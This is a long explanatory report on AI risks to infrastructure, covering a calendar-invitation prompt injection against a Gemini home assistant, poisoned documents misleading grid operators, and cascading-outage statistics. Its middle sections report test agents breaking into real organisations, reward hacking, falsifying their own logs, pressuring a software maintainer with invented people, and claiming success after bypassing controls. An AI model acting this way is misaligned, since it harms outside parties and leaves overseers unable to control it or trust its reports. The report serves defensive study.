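Adding a penalty may not be enough. If a day below 60 degrees subtracts 5 points from the objective but adds 6 for the energy saved, the controller will keep the temperature below 60 every day. A hard limit that blocks any setting below 60 prevents this.

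Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, tested this difference with simulated robots in 2019. The robots earned points for reaching a goal in an area that contained hazards. Robots trained only on points scored well but often ran into the hazards. Some methods that also set a limit on these collisions made them less frequent but lowered the score. The limits were part of the training and no outside check enforced them, so a robot could still break them, especially early on.

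Uber's braking rule had a similar gap, although its engineers wrote the rule by hand. They gave weight to a smooth ride and to avoiding false alarms, but none to slowing from 39 mph to 19 before hitting someone.

### A calendar invitation that opens the windows

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) used prompt injection to turn a Google Gemini assistant's legitimate access to household equipment against its owner. They planted text in a calendar invitation and tested the attack on their own accounts. When the user asked about upcoming events, the assistant opened the windows, switched on the boiler, and turned the lights on and off.

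The household devices accounted for three of the 14 scenarios. The others included leaking emails and streaming video of the user. Nassi and colleagues rated the scenarios by adapting a standard for car security. They scored the possible impact on money, daily life, safety and privacy, and kept the highest of the four scores. They then scored likelihood from 0 to 3 on six factors, such as the skill and equipment an attacker would need, and took the average.

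They reported that 73 percent of the threats posed a high to critical risk, although their list has ten such threats out of 14, or 71 percent. They rated opening the windows critical, and controlling the boiler and lights high. The physical effects are less alarming than these labels suggest. Opening the windows got the top impact score for privacy and a lower one for safety, which reflected the chance that a burglar might climb in. Controlling the boiler and lights had only a moderate impact, but the risk was rated high because the attack was so easy. None of the three got the top safety score, which is for threats to life, such as someone hijacking a moving car.

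Nassi and colleagues reported the attack to Google in February 2025, before they published. Google responded by asking users to confirm more of the sensitive actions, handling web links more strictly and adding classifiers that look for injected instructions. Google said it had validated these changes in extensive internal tests. It also called the techniques "theoretical", although the attack had opened real windows.

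The paper also estimates the risk that would remain after a set of defences that partly overlaps with Google's. The risk falls to medium for the windows and low for the boiler. Those results are sensitive to the researchers' judgement of how hard an attack would become. The six new likelihood scores are 1, 1, 3, 0, 0 and 2, which average 1.17, just under the 1.2 at which a threat stops being "unlikely". One extra point on any factor would raise the average to 1.33 and return the windows to high risk.

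### An operator with too little time

Thapa and colleagues describe an imagined electricity company where a tampered document leads an AI assistant to give operators unsafe advice. The assistant can cause harm this way without directly controlling any equipment. An out-of-date manual could have the same effect without an attacker.

Suppose a line is overloaded and will sag dangerously in 15 minutes. The assistant recommends opening a particular breaker and cites what looks like the right procedure. Checking the recommendation against the original drawings would take 20 minutes. Other alarms are sounding, and with no specific reason to doubt the advice, the operator opens the breaker. Power moves to neighbouring lines and loads them more heavily. Other programs draw on the same faulty document, so their output appears to confirm the decision, and staff take longer to find the mistake.

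A grid that can survive the loss of any one component should withstand a single wrong switching action. It would be worse if the operator in the scenario changed protection settings, because this would weaken the equipment meant to limit the damage from the next mistake.

Thapa and colleagues measure a defence by the time from the first unsafe action to its containment. If staff need 2 minutes to receive an alarm, 6 to understand it, 5 to obtain approval and 4 to reverse the switching, containment takes 17 minutes. Software that detects the error a minute sooner makes little difference if most of the delay comes from approval.

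The operator's acceptance is an example of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid and some without. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students using it missed about 41 percent of such events, compared with about 3 percent for students who had only the instruments. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though reliable instruments showed it was wrong.

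Trained grid operators may do better than students because they have more experience. Time pressure and fluent explanations would probably make the problem worse. Thapa and colleagues argue that language models intensify automation bias because their output is persuasive, but their paper reviews existing research and includes no measurements from a control room.

Too many warnings can produce the opposite error. Suppose a monitoring model checks a pump every five minutes and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of checks, or about three times a day. If a real fault occurs once in 10,000 checks, or about every five weeks, more than 99 percent of the alarms are false, and staff will soon learn to dismiss them. CISA therefore advises operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events, since a model with 99 percent accuracy can still be wrong most of the times it raises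 an alarm.

### Limits, second opinions and switching the AI off

A fixed limit on what the AI may do works even if no one knows why the AI went wrong. Boeing's repair of MCAS relied partly on such limits. The program now compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle rises too far, and can't push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up. In Google's cooling system, the data centre's own controls check each instruction from the AI against limits that the operators have set, and Google gave up some energy savings to keep those limits narrow.

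Limits help less when the harmful action is acceptable at other times. Driving along a street, opening a window and opening a breaker are all normal actions that are dangerous only in some circumstances. A rule could forbid the assistant to open windows while nobody is at home, but driverless cars use AI to avoid the need to write such rules for every situation on a road.

Separate safety systems cover some of these cases because they respond to what the equipment physically does, however the AI interpreted its inputs. They need their own sensors, and operators have to leave them switched on, which Uber did not do. CISA cautions that AI may not meet the strict standards for certifying safety equipment, which is a good reason to build these systems with simpler technology.

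Human approval failed in Tempe because the operator was not watching, and in Austin because the human assistant gave the wrong answer. It suits the home assistant better because the owner knows whether they asked for the windows to open. The operator in the electricity example lacks that kind of knowledge and would need a second source of information. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other sensors and what they see and hear themselves. It also warns that when AI controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before anyone notices.

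The remaining option is to return to conventional control. CISA tells operators to decide in advance how poor the AI's performance must become before they do this, and to plan how to bypass the AI. A performance threshold works if the model becomes visibly erratic, but it would not catch the drifting sensor or the tank at 42 degrees, where every figure on the screen looks good. A conventional controller connected to the same faulty sensor would make the same mistake. Staff also need regular practice to stay able to run the plant without AI.

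Thapa and colleagues favour giving AI as little authority as the job allows. An assistant might read data but not change it, or prepare an instruction that a separate program has to check, with a way to undo the result. This slows the work somewhat, and not every physical action can be undone. Software can close a window it opened by mistake, but some harms are irreversible, such as a tenant inhaling bacteria.

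The guidance from CISA and its partners is voluntary, and it acknowledges that current technical standards for AI were written mainly for office systems. It advises buyers to insist on contracts that let them disable AI features and require the supplier to report any sign that the AI can give bad advice. It also recommends testing in simulation first, then on real hardware outside the plant, and only then in production. Tests before production can include a broken sensor, a flood or a planted instruction, which an operator would not want to try on a working plant.

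## AI agents that exceed their instructions on live networks

An AI agent with a goal and a network connection can break into other people's computer systems to reach that goal, even when nobody has ordered an attack or tampered with the text it reads. During 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute all disclosed that agents under test had acted against real organisations without permission. None of them reported that an agent had reached industrial equipment or injured anyone.

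### How a blocked task turns into a break-in

In May 2026, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet to complete as part of its training. The task was unintentionally impossible because the information was in online documents and the agent had no internet access. After working on it for a long time, the agent tried to break through to the internet but failed, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026.

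An office worker would probably have told someone that the links didn't open. Training can teach an agent to work around such obstacles instead of reporting them, because software scores the result and strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. In another of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the site offered no way to set one. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine, changed the time and earned the reward. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a model earns its reward in a way the designers did not intend. OpenAI found that as it trained the model that later drove the July attack, agents probed their surroundings more often.

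Overstepping differs from misuse, in which a person wants the intrusion and the AI helps, as Claude helped the attacker at Monterrey's water utility. It also differs from a controller's misreading, which a correct reading would fix, because an agent that oversteps may understand its situation well. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that agents joined the July attack even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. The three came from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI.

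### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on a hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's own trials. Some of those 198 may be impossible. Agents found one another and set up an unauthorised message board, and 93 percent of the tasks they discussed there were among the 198 unsolved ones. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

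Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of the server programs that process the company's datasets. They downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling one of these programs to having administrator access across several groups of servers. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping what it could do, according to Fortune (2026).

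Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and linked it to the intrusion the next day, nine days after the intrusion began. OpenAI could have intervened much earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

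The two investigations reached different conclusions about what the agents were looking for. OpenAI says they were trying to find solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The question remains open, because these three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. On either account, the agents attacked Hugging Face because they expected it to hold something useful.

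The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors ultimately see. Anyone who supervises an agent therefore needs a record that the agent cannot write to.

### Intrusions in other tests

On 18 June an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). The agent overstepped while researching public spending on medicines, an ordinary office task rather than a hacking test. It reached aggregate health statistics and file names. OpenAI had no indication that it reached patients' personal details, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Experts urge tighter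 AI controls after Medicare breach*. OpenAI took three months to disclose the intrusion.

After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into three organisations. The earliest took place in April, about three months before the review found it. Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the test, had left the machines connected.

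In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share its name with the fictional target. It took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, then used login details from one of them to get further into a security company. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything.

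These were partly misreadings, since the models had false information about where they were. But the models reacted differently from one another once there were signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7 identified the systems as real and carried on, while the research model stopped. Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, then reasoned that it must be in a simulation, partly because the machines gave the year as 2026.

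A configuration mistake by Irregular also gave a Meta model internet access during a test, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. The model changed another company's internal systems, but Meta has not said what the changes were. Google also traced its own case of unauthorised access to a misconfigured test environment. In October the Indian government's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, said models under test had read business records in Indian organisations' live systems. None of the organisations had detected the intrusion, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026).

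Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and the police marked the tip as spam, according to Khaama Press' *Anthropic Reports AI Misbehavior on US Government Websites*. Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*.

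### The UK institute's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* provides the most systematic figures, covering 122 runs of a hacking exercise by seven models. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35.

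Agents misbehaved in nine of 43 runs (21 percent), but this is not a general rate of misbehaviour. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained campaign, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise look impossible by legitimate means, although other agents overstepped even when they had what they needed.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code, but the maintainer refused. The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and shut everything down within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented success.

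Anthropic later examined the same events and found it very difficult to turn Mythos 5 away from the attack once it had begun, even after telling the model that it was dealing with real developers, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Operators should therefore be able to stop an agent by cutting its connection.

### How far the agents got towards machinery

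The first two of the six steps from cause to harm occurred in these cases, though only on ordinary computer networks. An initiating cause arose without any attacker, and agents gained access to systems that the systems' owners had meant to protect. The agents ran programs on servers, copied data and altered some records, but nobody has reported the third step, a command that changes what equipment does. Because there was no physical effect, the cases provide no evidence about whether protection would have failed or people would have been exposed to harm.

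Booz Allen's laboratory models could operate equipment, but they moved a robotic arm only on a task that their operators had set. The July incidents showed a tendency to exceed instructions, but there is no public case of an AI agent doing so while operating physical equipment.

There may be cases that nobody has disclosed. Meta has not named the company its model entered, and CERT-In has not named the Indian organisations. According to Tom's Guide, OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations possibly affected by its agents. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that companies and security researchers are looking into tens of thousands of incidents. Many may be trivial, but it is too early to say that no agent has accessed a controller.

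An agent could also disturb equipment accidentally. In 2005 David Duggan of the US government's Sandia National Laboratories described a routine network scan that made an idle robotic arm, nearly three metres long, swing through 180 degrees. Another scan froze equipment at a chip factory and ruined $50,000 worth of silicon wafers. Newer controllers generally handle unexpected traffic better, but plants keep old ones for decades. A search across 9,000 targets, like the one by Anthropic's research model, could include some of these older controllers.

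OpenAI had a purely digital accident of this kind on 4 July, when its agents sent so much traffic through an internal software service that the service stopped working. No one has reported that the outage served any goal the agents were pursuing.

### Were these near misses for infrastructure?

Leo Simonovich, global head of industrial cyber and digital security at Siemens Energy, argues in POWER, an electricity industry magazine, that infrastructure operators should treat the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents as near misses. In industrial safety, a near miss is an event that could easily have hurt someone but didn't, such as a dropped hammer landing beside a worker. Companies investigate near misses because a similar event may injure someone later.

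Simonovich points out that the attacks were side effects of attempts to do something else, so an operator can be harmed even if nobody intends to attack it. Two companies had such incidents separately, so a fluke is unlikely. He adds that AI can find and exploit a flaw within 15 minutes, while infrastructure companies take months to discover an incident and recover from it. He gives no source for the 15-minute figure, and the agents in July took about three days to get from the internet into Hugging Face. Siemens Energy also sells security services to the operators he is advising.

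The agents were looking for something connected with their test, which a power station would not have, so they did not attack one. But Opus 4.7 attacked a real company only because of its name. AISI and others also test models on simulated industrial sites, and if one of those shared a name with a real waterworks, the same configuration mistake could lead an agent to attack the real one. This is the best argument for Simonovich's view, because it requires only a repeat of a mistake that testers have already made.

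The main argument against this concern is that the test conditions differed from ordinary use. The models in the hacking tests were told to break into something, and the testers had switched off safeguards that customers normally get. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial products cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. If one agent in 20 overstepped without these additions, a hundredfold cut would still leave one in 2,000 doing so. The rate for ordinary work should be lower still, since few office tasks involve instructions to hack.

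The Australian case suggests it would not be zero. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* describes a smaller workplace example. A coding assistant could not find the file it normally used for a login, so it collected other passwords stored on the computer. The report comes from NordLayer, a security vendor. No break-in followed, but the assistant responded to a missing resource much as OpenAI's agents did.

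Simonovich also writes that today's agents are "the least-capable threats future infrastructure will ever face". That is probably true of their skill, but more skilled agents will not necessarily exceed their instructions more often. In Anthropic's three incidents, only the newest model stopped, although Anthropic cautions that these are not a controlled comparison. By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra was better at completing tasks, but the company delayed it in September because of unauthorised behaviour.

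One of the July investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a "major warning shot". That seems fair for companies that run agents or keep valuable data online. For infrastructure operators, the incidents are better evidence that accidents can start in a new way than that a disaster almost happened. Most of Simonovich's advice would be sound either way. He recommends faster software updates, separate networks, accounts with as few permissions as possible, and backups of known safe settings.

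### Changes to testing

AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test. It is building finer network controls and monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen, and it will check that tasks have a legitimate solution. OpenAI stopped all use of the model that drove the July attack and is adding several independent barriers around its research systems. In October, Anthropic further restricted internet access for some models being tested. The Insider reported that the Trump administration told AI companies in October to notify victims and deal with any incidents.

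METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents defied their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with access to the models and their training data.

These measures apply to laboratories, so a utility that gives an agent a long task and a password has to set its own limits. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* reports that many companies cannot see what their agents are doing. Paul Cragg of the security company NormCyber told ITPro that an agent sometimes changes a setting or bypasses a control and then reports that everything went fine. If this happened at a pumping station, the operator would need a separate pressure gauge to detect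 the problem.

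## How failures spread and how outages kill

A false pressure reading at one pumping station puts only that station's customers at risk. A fault can cut off a whole region only if it spreads from one system to another or strikes many places at once. The number of deaths then depends more on how long the outage lasts and on the weather than on how many people lose service.

### How one fault becomes many

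Some faults spread because one service physically depends on another. During severe cold in Texas in February 2021, gas wells and pipelines froze and power stations ran short of fuel. The grid operator cut off customers to keep the grid from collapsing. Some of these cuts stopped the electric equipment that gas producers use to collect and compress gas, so the power stations received even less. Waterworks also lost power, and the disruption to water supplies affected more than 14 million people.

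Common-cause failures, such as those from shared software, can occur even when the parts that fail don't depend on each other. Power lines are a good place to measure them. *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data* (Dobson, Carrington and colleagues, 2017) covers 14 years of records from a North American utility with 614 lines. In 8.4 percent of initial failures, two lines failed within about a minute of each other, compared with at most 0.2 percent if lines failed independently. In more than half of these pairs, the two lines met at a substation, where one fault can probably make the protection equipment disconnect both.

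Automatic systems can also react to one another. If one program responds to a fault and a second treats that response as a new fault, the disturbance can grow even though both programs are working as designed.

### A branching model

A simple model gives a sense of how far failures spread. Suppose each failure causes r further failures on average. The first failure causes r others, those cause r² more, and so on, so the expected total is

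1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r), if r is below 1

Let r be the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. If r is 0.5, one initial failure leads to two in total. If r is 0.9, it leads to ten, and lowering r from 0.9 to 0.8 halves that to five. If r is 1 or above, the total has no limit, so the failures continue until somebody stops them or nothing is left to fail.

Dobson and colleagues measured r for the power lines by treating outages less than an hour apart as part of the same cascade. Each outage led to 0.28 more on average, so one initial outage led to an expected total of about 1.4, including itself. Although that average is low and 84 percent of cascades never went beyond the initial outages, 0.7 percent involved ten or more.

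r was 0.55 in cascades that involved bad weather and 0.13 in the rest. Dobson and colleagues caution that a storm can knock down several lines separately within an hour, so the higher figure probably overstates how often one outage caused the next.

The model treats r as constant, but r can change as a grid fails. Each lost line pushes power onto the others, making further failures more likely, while operators work to make them less likely. The model also gives every failure equal weight, whether the line supplies a hospital or an empty warehouse. Finally, it assumes a single initial failure. If N systems fail at the outset, the expected total is N/(1 − r), so a fault that hits millions of machines at once is serious even if r is zero.

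*Obtaining statistics of cascading line outages spreading in an electric transmission network* (2015) argues that modeling cascades roughly is better than ignoring them. That is reasonable for power lines, where utilities log every outage. Nobody has comparable records of failures that spread from the grid to telephones and then to hospitals, so a value of r for a whole society would be a guess.

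### Networks that depend on each other

Power stations need communications networks for control, and those networks need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) models two networks in which every node, such as a power station or a computer, depends on one node in the other network.

They removed random nodes from the first network, which disabled their partners in the second. Any node cut off from the main connected part of its network then stopped working, and so did its partner. Failures spread back and forth between the networks until no more nodes failed.

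A single random network has a large connected part as long as its nodes average more than one link each. For the coupled pair, the threshold is about 2.45 links. With four links per node, a single network keeps a large connected part until it has lost 75 percent of its nodes, but the coupled pair collapses after losing about 39 percent. The collapse is also abrupt, with the share of nodes still working dropping from almost a third to practically none at that point.

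This result depends on strong assumptions. A real power station does not stop the moment it loses its data link, and many communication sites have batteries. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014) replaced the abstract nodes with a model of power flowing through Poland's grid. When 5 percent of the grid's nodes failed at random, more connections to the communication network made the grid sturdier, because operators could see which lines were overloaded and reduce demand or generation in time. This was true even when local power cuts sometimes disabled communications. Connections did harm only in an extreme version of the model, in which losing communications immediately shut down local generators and cut off local customers.

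The criticism is convincing for accidents, but Korkali and colleagues simulated only random failures and assumed that the control system chose the best response. They did not test cases where an intruder sends the commands or an AI system chooses the wrong ones. In those cases, the same connections could spread the damage. The grid itself was also more fragile in their physical model than in a simple contagion model, because rerouted power can overload a line hundreds of miles away.

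### CrowdStrike, Iberia and Amazon

Large accidental outages give a better idea of scale than abstract networks do. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its protective software, which made them crash and restart repeatedly. A flaw in the program that checks updates had let the file through, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million machines had been hit, which Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts at less than 1 percent of all Windows computers. The effects were widespread because many essential services used CrowdStrike, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

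Withdrawing the file did not fix the computers that had already crashed, so staff had to repair many of them by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99 percent of its Windows installations were back online ten days later.

The outage's effect on patients is uncertain. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) checked remotely whether US hospitals' internet services responded, and found disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals. Of the 1,098 affected services, 239 directly involved patient care, including access to scans and fetal monitoring. Most of the hospitals whose recovery could be timed were back within six hours, but about 8 percent took more than two days. The study couldn't show whether nurses had another way to get the same information, and it didn't measure deaths or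 injuries.

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 cut power to more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal. High voltage disconnected generators, and each disconnection pushed the voltage up further, so the grid collapsed within about half a minute. Portugal's transmission grid was working again after about 12 hours and Spain's after about 16. Press reports linked at least eight deaths to the blackout. A family of three in Galicia died from generator fumes, and others reportedly died after breathing equipment lost power or a candle started a fire.

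Amazon's cloud outage of 20 October 2025 started with two automatic programs that maintained the addresses of a database service in Virginia. According to Amazon, one program was running late and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. The other then deleted the old list because it was out of date, which left the service with no addresses. Engineers restored the list in under three hours, but Amazon's other systems had built up a backlog. Automatic health checks then removed working equipment from service, and engineers had to switch off part of that protection.

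The outage disrupted thousands of companies around the world, including banks, messaging apps and makers of connected devices. Full recovery took about 15 hours. Some owners of internet-controlled beds reported that their beds got stuck at an uncomfortable temperature or angle. No public report appears to have linked a death to the outage.

### How an outage kills

Cold is the main danger when heating fails in winter. An elderly person in an unheated flat can develop hypothermia, and people who try to keep warm with a generator or a barbecue can die of carbon monoxide poisoning. Heat is a similar danger when fans and air conditioners stop during a heatwave. Portable oxygen machines often have batteries that last only a few hours, so patients at home need a spare oxygen cylinder or somewhere with power to go.

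Phone masts fail as their batteries run down, and emergency calls may not get through. After a cardiac arrest, the chance of survival falls by roughly 7 to 10 percent for every minute without CPR and defibrillation, so a five-minute delay in getting through can be fatal. In September 2025, a botched firewall upgrade at the Australian phone company Optus blocked hundreds of emergency calls over about 13 hours, and authorities investigated several deaths.

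Losing water usually kills more slowly, because people can drink bottled water for a while. Dialysis patients are an exception, because a single session uses more than 100 litres of purified water and most of them need three sessions a week.

Many of these deaths are recorded as ordinary deaths. Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell compared deaths in New York City during the August 2003 blackout with the number expected for the season and weather. They estimated about 90 additional deaths, most of them from disease rather than accidents. If that pattern is typical, the press count for Iberia is too low, although New York was hot and Iberia had mild spring weather.

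### Counting the dead in Texas

The 2021 Texas blackout lasted longer and came in much worse weather. More than 4.5 million homes lost electricity, some for several days. Using death certificates and investigations, the state health department attributed 246 deaths to the storm: 161 from cold, 25 from existing illnesses that worsened, 22 from road accidents, 19 from carbon monoxide, 10 from fires and 9 from falls.

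BuzzFeed News journalists instead used trends from earlier years to estimate how many Texans would normally have died that week, then compared that estimate with the actual number of deaths, excluding those from COVID-19. They found about 700 excess deaths, with a plausible range of 426 to 978. This method can count deaths from heart attacks that no doctor connected with the cold, but it can't identify individual victims, and the pandemic made normal mortality harder to estimate.

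Neither figure separates deaths caused by the blackout from other deaths. Some people would have died in the storm even with electricity, and most of the road accidents presumably had more to do with ice. It is reasonable to conclude that the cold and the loss of power together killed hundreds of people, but the evidence doesn't support a more exact number.

The Texas outage probably killed far more people than the Iberian one, though it affected far fewer. Duration and temperature explain much of the difference. An intruder who cuts off heating for an hour in spring may cause no deaths, but the same command during a week of hard frost could cause many if staff can't reverse it.

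### Deaths during hospital ransomware attacks

Ransomware locks an organisation's files until the organisation pays. When an attack forces a hospital back to manual procedures, the disruption lasts more than 24 days on average, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*. Most of the hospital disruption on the day of the CrowdStrike update was far shorter. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a review that draws partly on social media posts, describes failures of laboratory refrigerators and of paging and door systems that staff needed to reach patients in an emergency.

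The best-known estimate of deaths comes from Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay at the University of Minnesota. They combined a list of attacks on US hospitals with insurance records from Medicare, which mainly covers people over 65. Attacked hospitals may send the sickest new patients elsewhere, which would distort a comparison of all their patients. The researchers therefore studied patients who were already in hospital when an attack began, and compared them with patients at other times and at hospitals that had not been attacked.

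Normally about 3 in 100 such patients died in hospital, but during an attack about 4 in 100 did. The researchers estimated that attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. This total leaves out younger patients, people whom ambulances took elsewhere and anyone who died after going home. The estimate is based on a fairly small number of deaths, and other differences between the hospitals could explain part of the increase.

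Neighbouring hospitals also come under strain. Christian Dameff and colleagues found that during a month-long attack on a San Diego hospital group in 2021, ambulance arrivals at two nearby emergency departments rose by 35 percent and the median wait rose from 21 to 31 minutes. The extra patients overloaded these departments, although the attack had not infected their computers.

Other evidence that outages cause deaths is less clear. The WannaCry attack led British hospitals to cancel almost 20,000 appointments in 2017, according to *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion*, but Saira Ghafur and colleagues found no significant rise in deaths at the affected hospitals. In 2020 a woman died after a cyberattack on a Düsseldorf hospital forced her ambulance to go elsewhere. German prosecutors investigated and concluded that she would probably have died anyway. In 2025 a London hospital trust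 said that a long wait for a blood test was one of several factors in a patient's death during the 2024 cyberattack on its laboratory supplier.

Ransomware has therefore very likely killed people, though probably dozens rather than thousands in the American data. Investigators can rarely prove that an attack caused a particular death, because the patients were already ill.

### What AI adds

The strongest evidence that AI could increase common-cause failure is that different models often make the same mistakes. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The more accurate models tended to make similar mistakes even when different companies had built them. A second model is therefore a weaker check on the first than a buyer might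 expect. However, the study used written questions and did not test decisions like those made at a power station.

Errors are more dangerous when many systems make them at the same time. Suppose 40 utilities each use a forecasting model that makes a serious error on one day in 100. If the errors are independent, the chance that ten or more utilities have one on the same day is less than one in 100 billion. If all 40 use the same model with the same data, they can all fail together on one day in 100. The average is 0.4 failures a day in both cases, but utilities that all fail together can't help their neighbours.

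Robotaxis have already stopped in groups when they lost a shared service or faced the same unfamiliar conditions. There is no comparable public record of AI carrying a failure from one kind of infrastructure to another. Thapa and colleagues used 157 sources on how AI helps attackers and defenders but only 23 on how failures spread between systems, and they call the evidence on this spread sparse.

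AI could also speed up cascades that now take hours. That would make little difference to an event like the Iberian collapse, which was already too fast for people to stop. It could matter more for decisions that people now make over minutes or hours, such as where to send scarce gas. For example, a gas company's AI might reduce supplies to power stations during a freeze, and the grid company's AI might respond by cutting power to gas compressors because that sheds a lot of demand at little cost. The Texas loop could then repeat several times before anyone at either company noticed. This is conjecture, but people or ordinary software have already taken each of these steps.

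Thapa and colleagues also suggest that AI meant to protect equipment could amplify a disturbance. Protective software made things worse in the cases of the CrowdStrike update and Amazon's health checks, and neither case required a language model. Companies can limit this danger by releasing updates to a few machines first, as CrowdStrike promised to do after its outage, and by letting staff switch off automatic responses.

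### Whether small harms add up to a collapse

A large outage may do damage that lasts after service returns. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) proposes an "accumulative hypothesis", in which many smaller harms from AI could wear down society's ability to recover until one more shock causes an irreversible collapse. The paper contrasts this with a sudden catastrophe caused by a superintelligence.

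Her example is set in 2035. AI-written propaganda and surveillance have destroyed trust in institutions, automated trading has made markets unstable, and botnets of household devices attack power grids and communications. A cyberattack then blacks out parts of three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, distrustful governments fail to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) makes a similar argument in three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, the harms will make one another much worse, and the combined result could be catastrophic. Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to investigate. He sets aside the possibility that AI will strengthen defences more than attacks, so his paper can't show whether AI makes society more fragile overall.

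Hurricane Maria is good evidence that harms can compound. It wrecked Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017, and some residents had no electricity for almost a year. Phones, water supplies, roads and hospitals failed at the same time. The government had officially counted 64 deaths before researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths in the six months after the storm, about one for every 1,100 residents.

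A model in which each failure automatically causes the next leaves out people's ability to repair and improvise. Puerto Rico recovered, although slowly and with outside help. Since 2022 Ukraine has kept its grid running through repeated missile and drone attacks with emergency repairs, planned power cuts and imported electricity. On a smaller scale, when hospitals lost their communication systems in an attack in South Africa, clinicians used Gmail and social media, which put patients' privacy at risk but kept information moving.

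Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that earlier societies survived collapses. She points out that today's world is much more interconnected and gives COVID-19 as an example. The pandemic shows how quickly a local crisis can become global. But it killed millions of people without permanently disabling electricity, water or government in most countries, so it is poor evidence that an irreversible collapse could happen.

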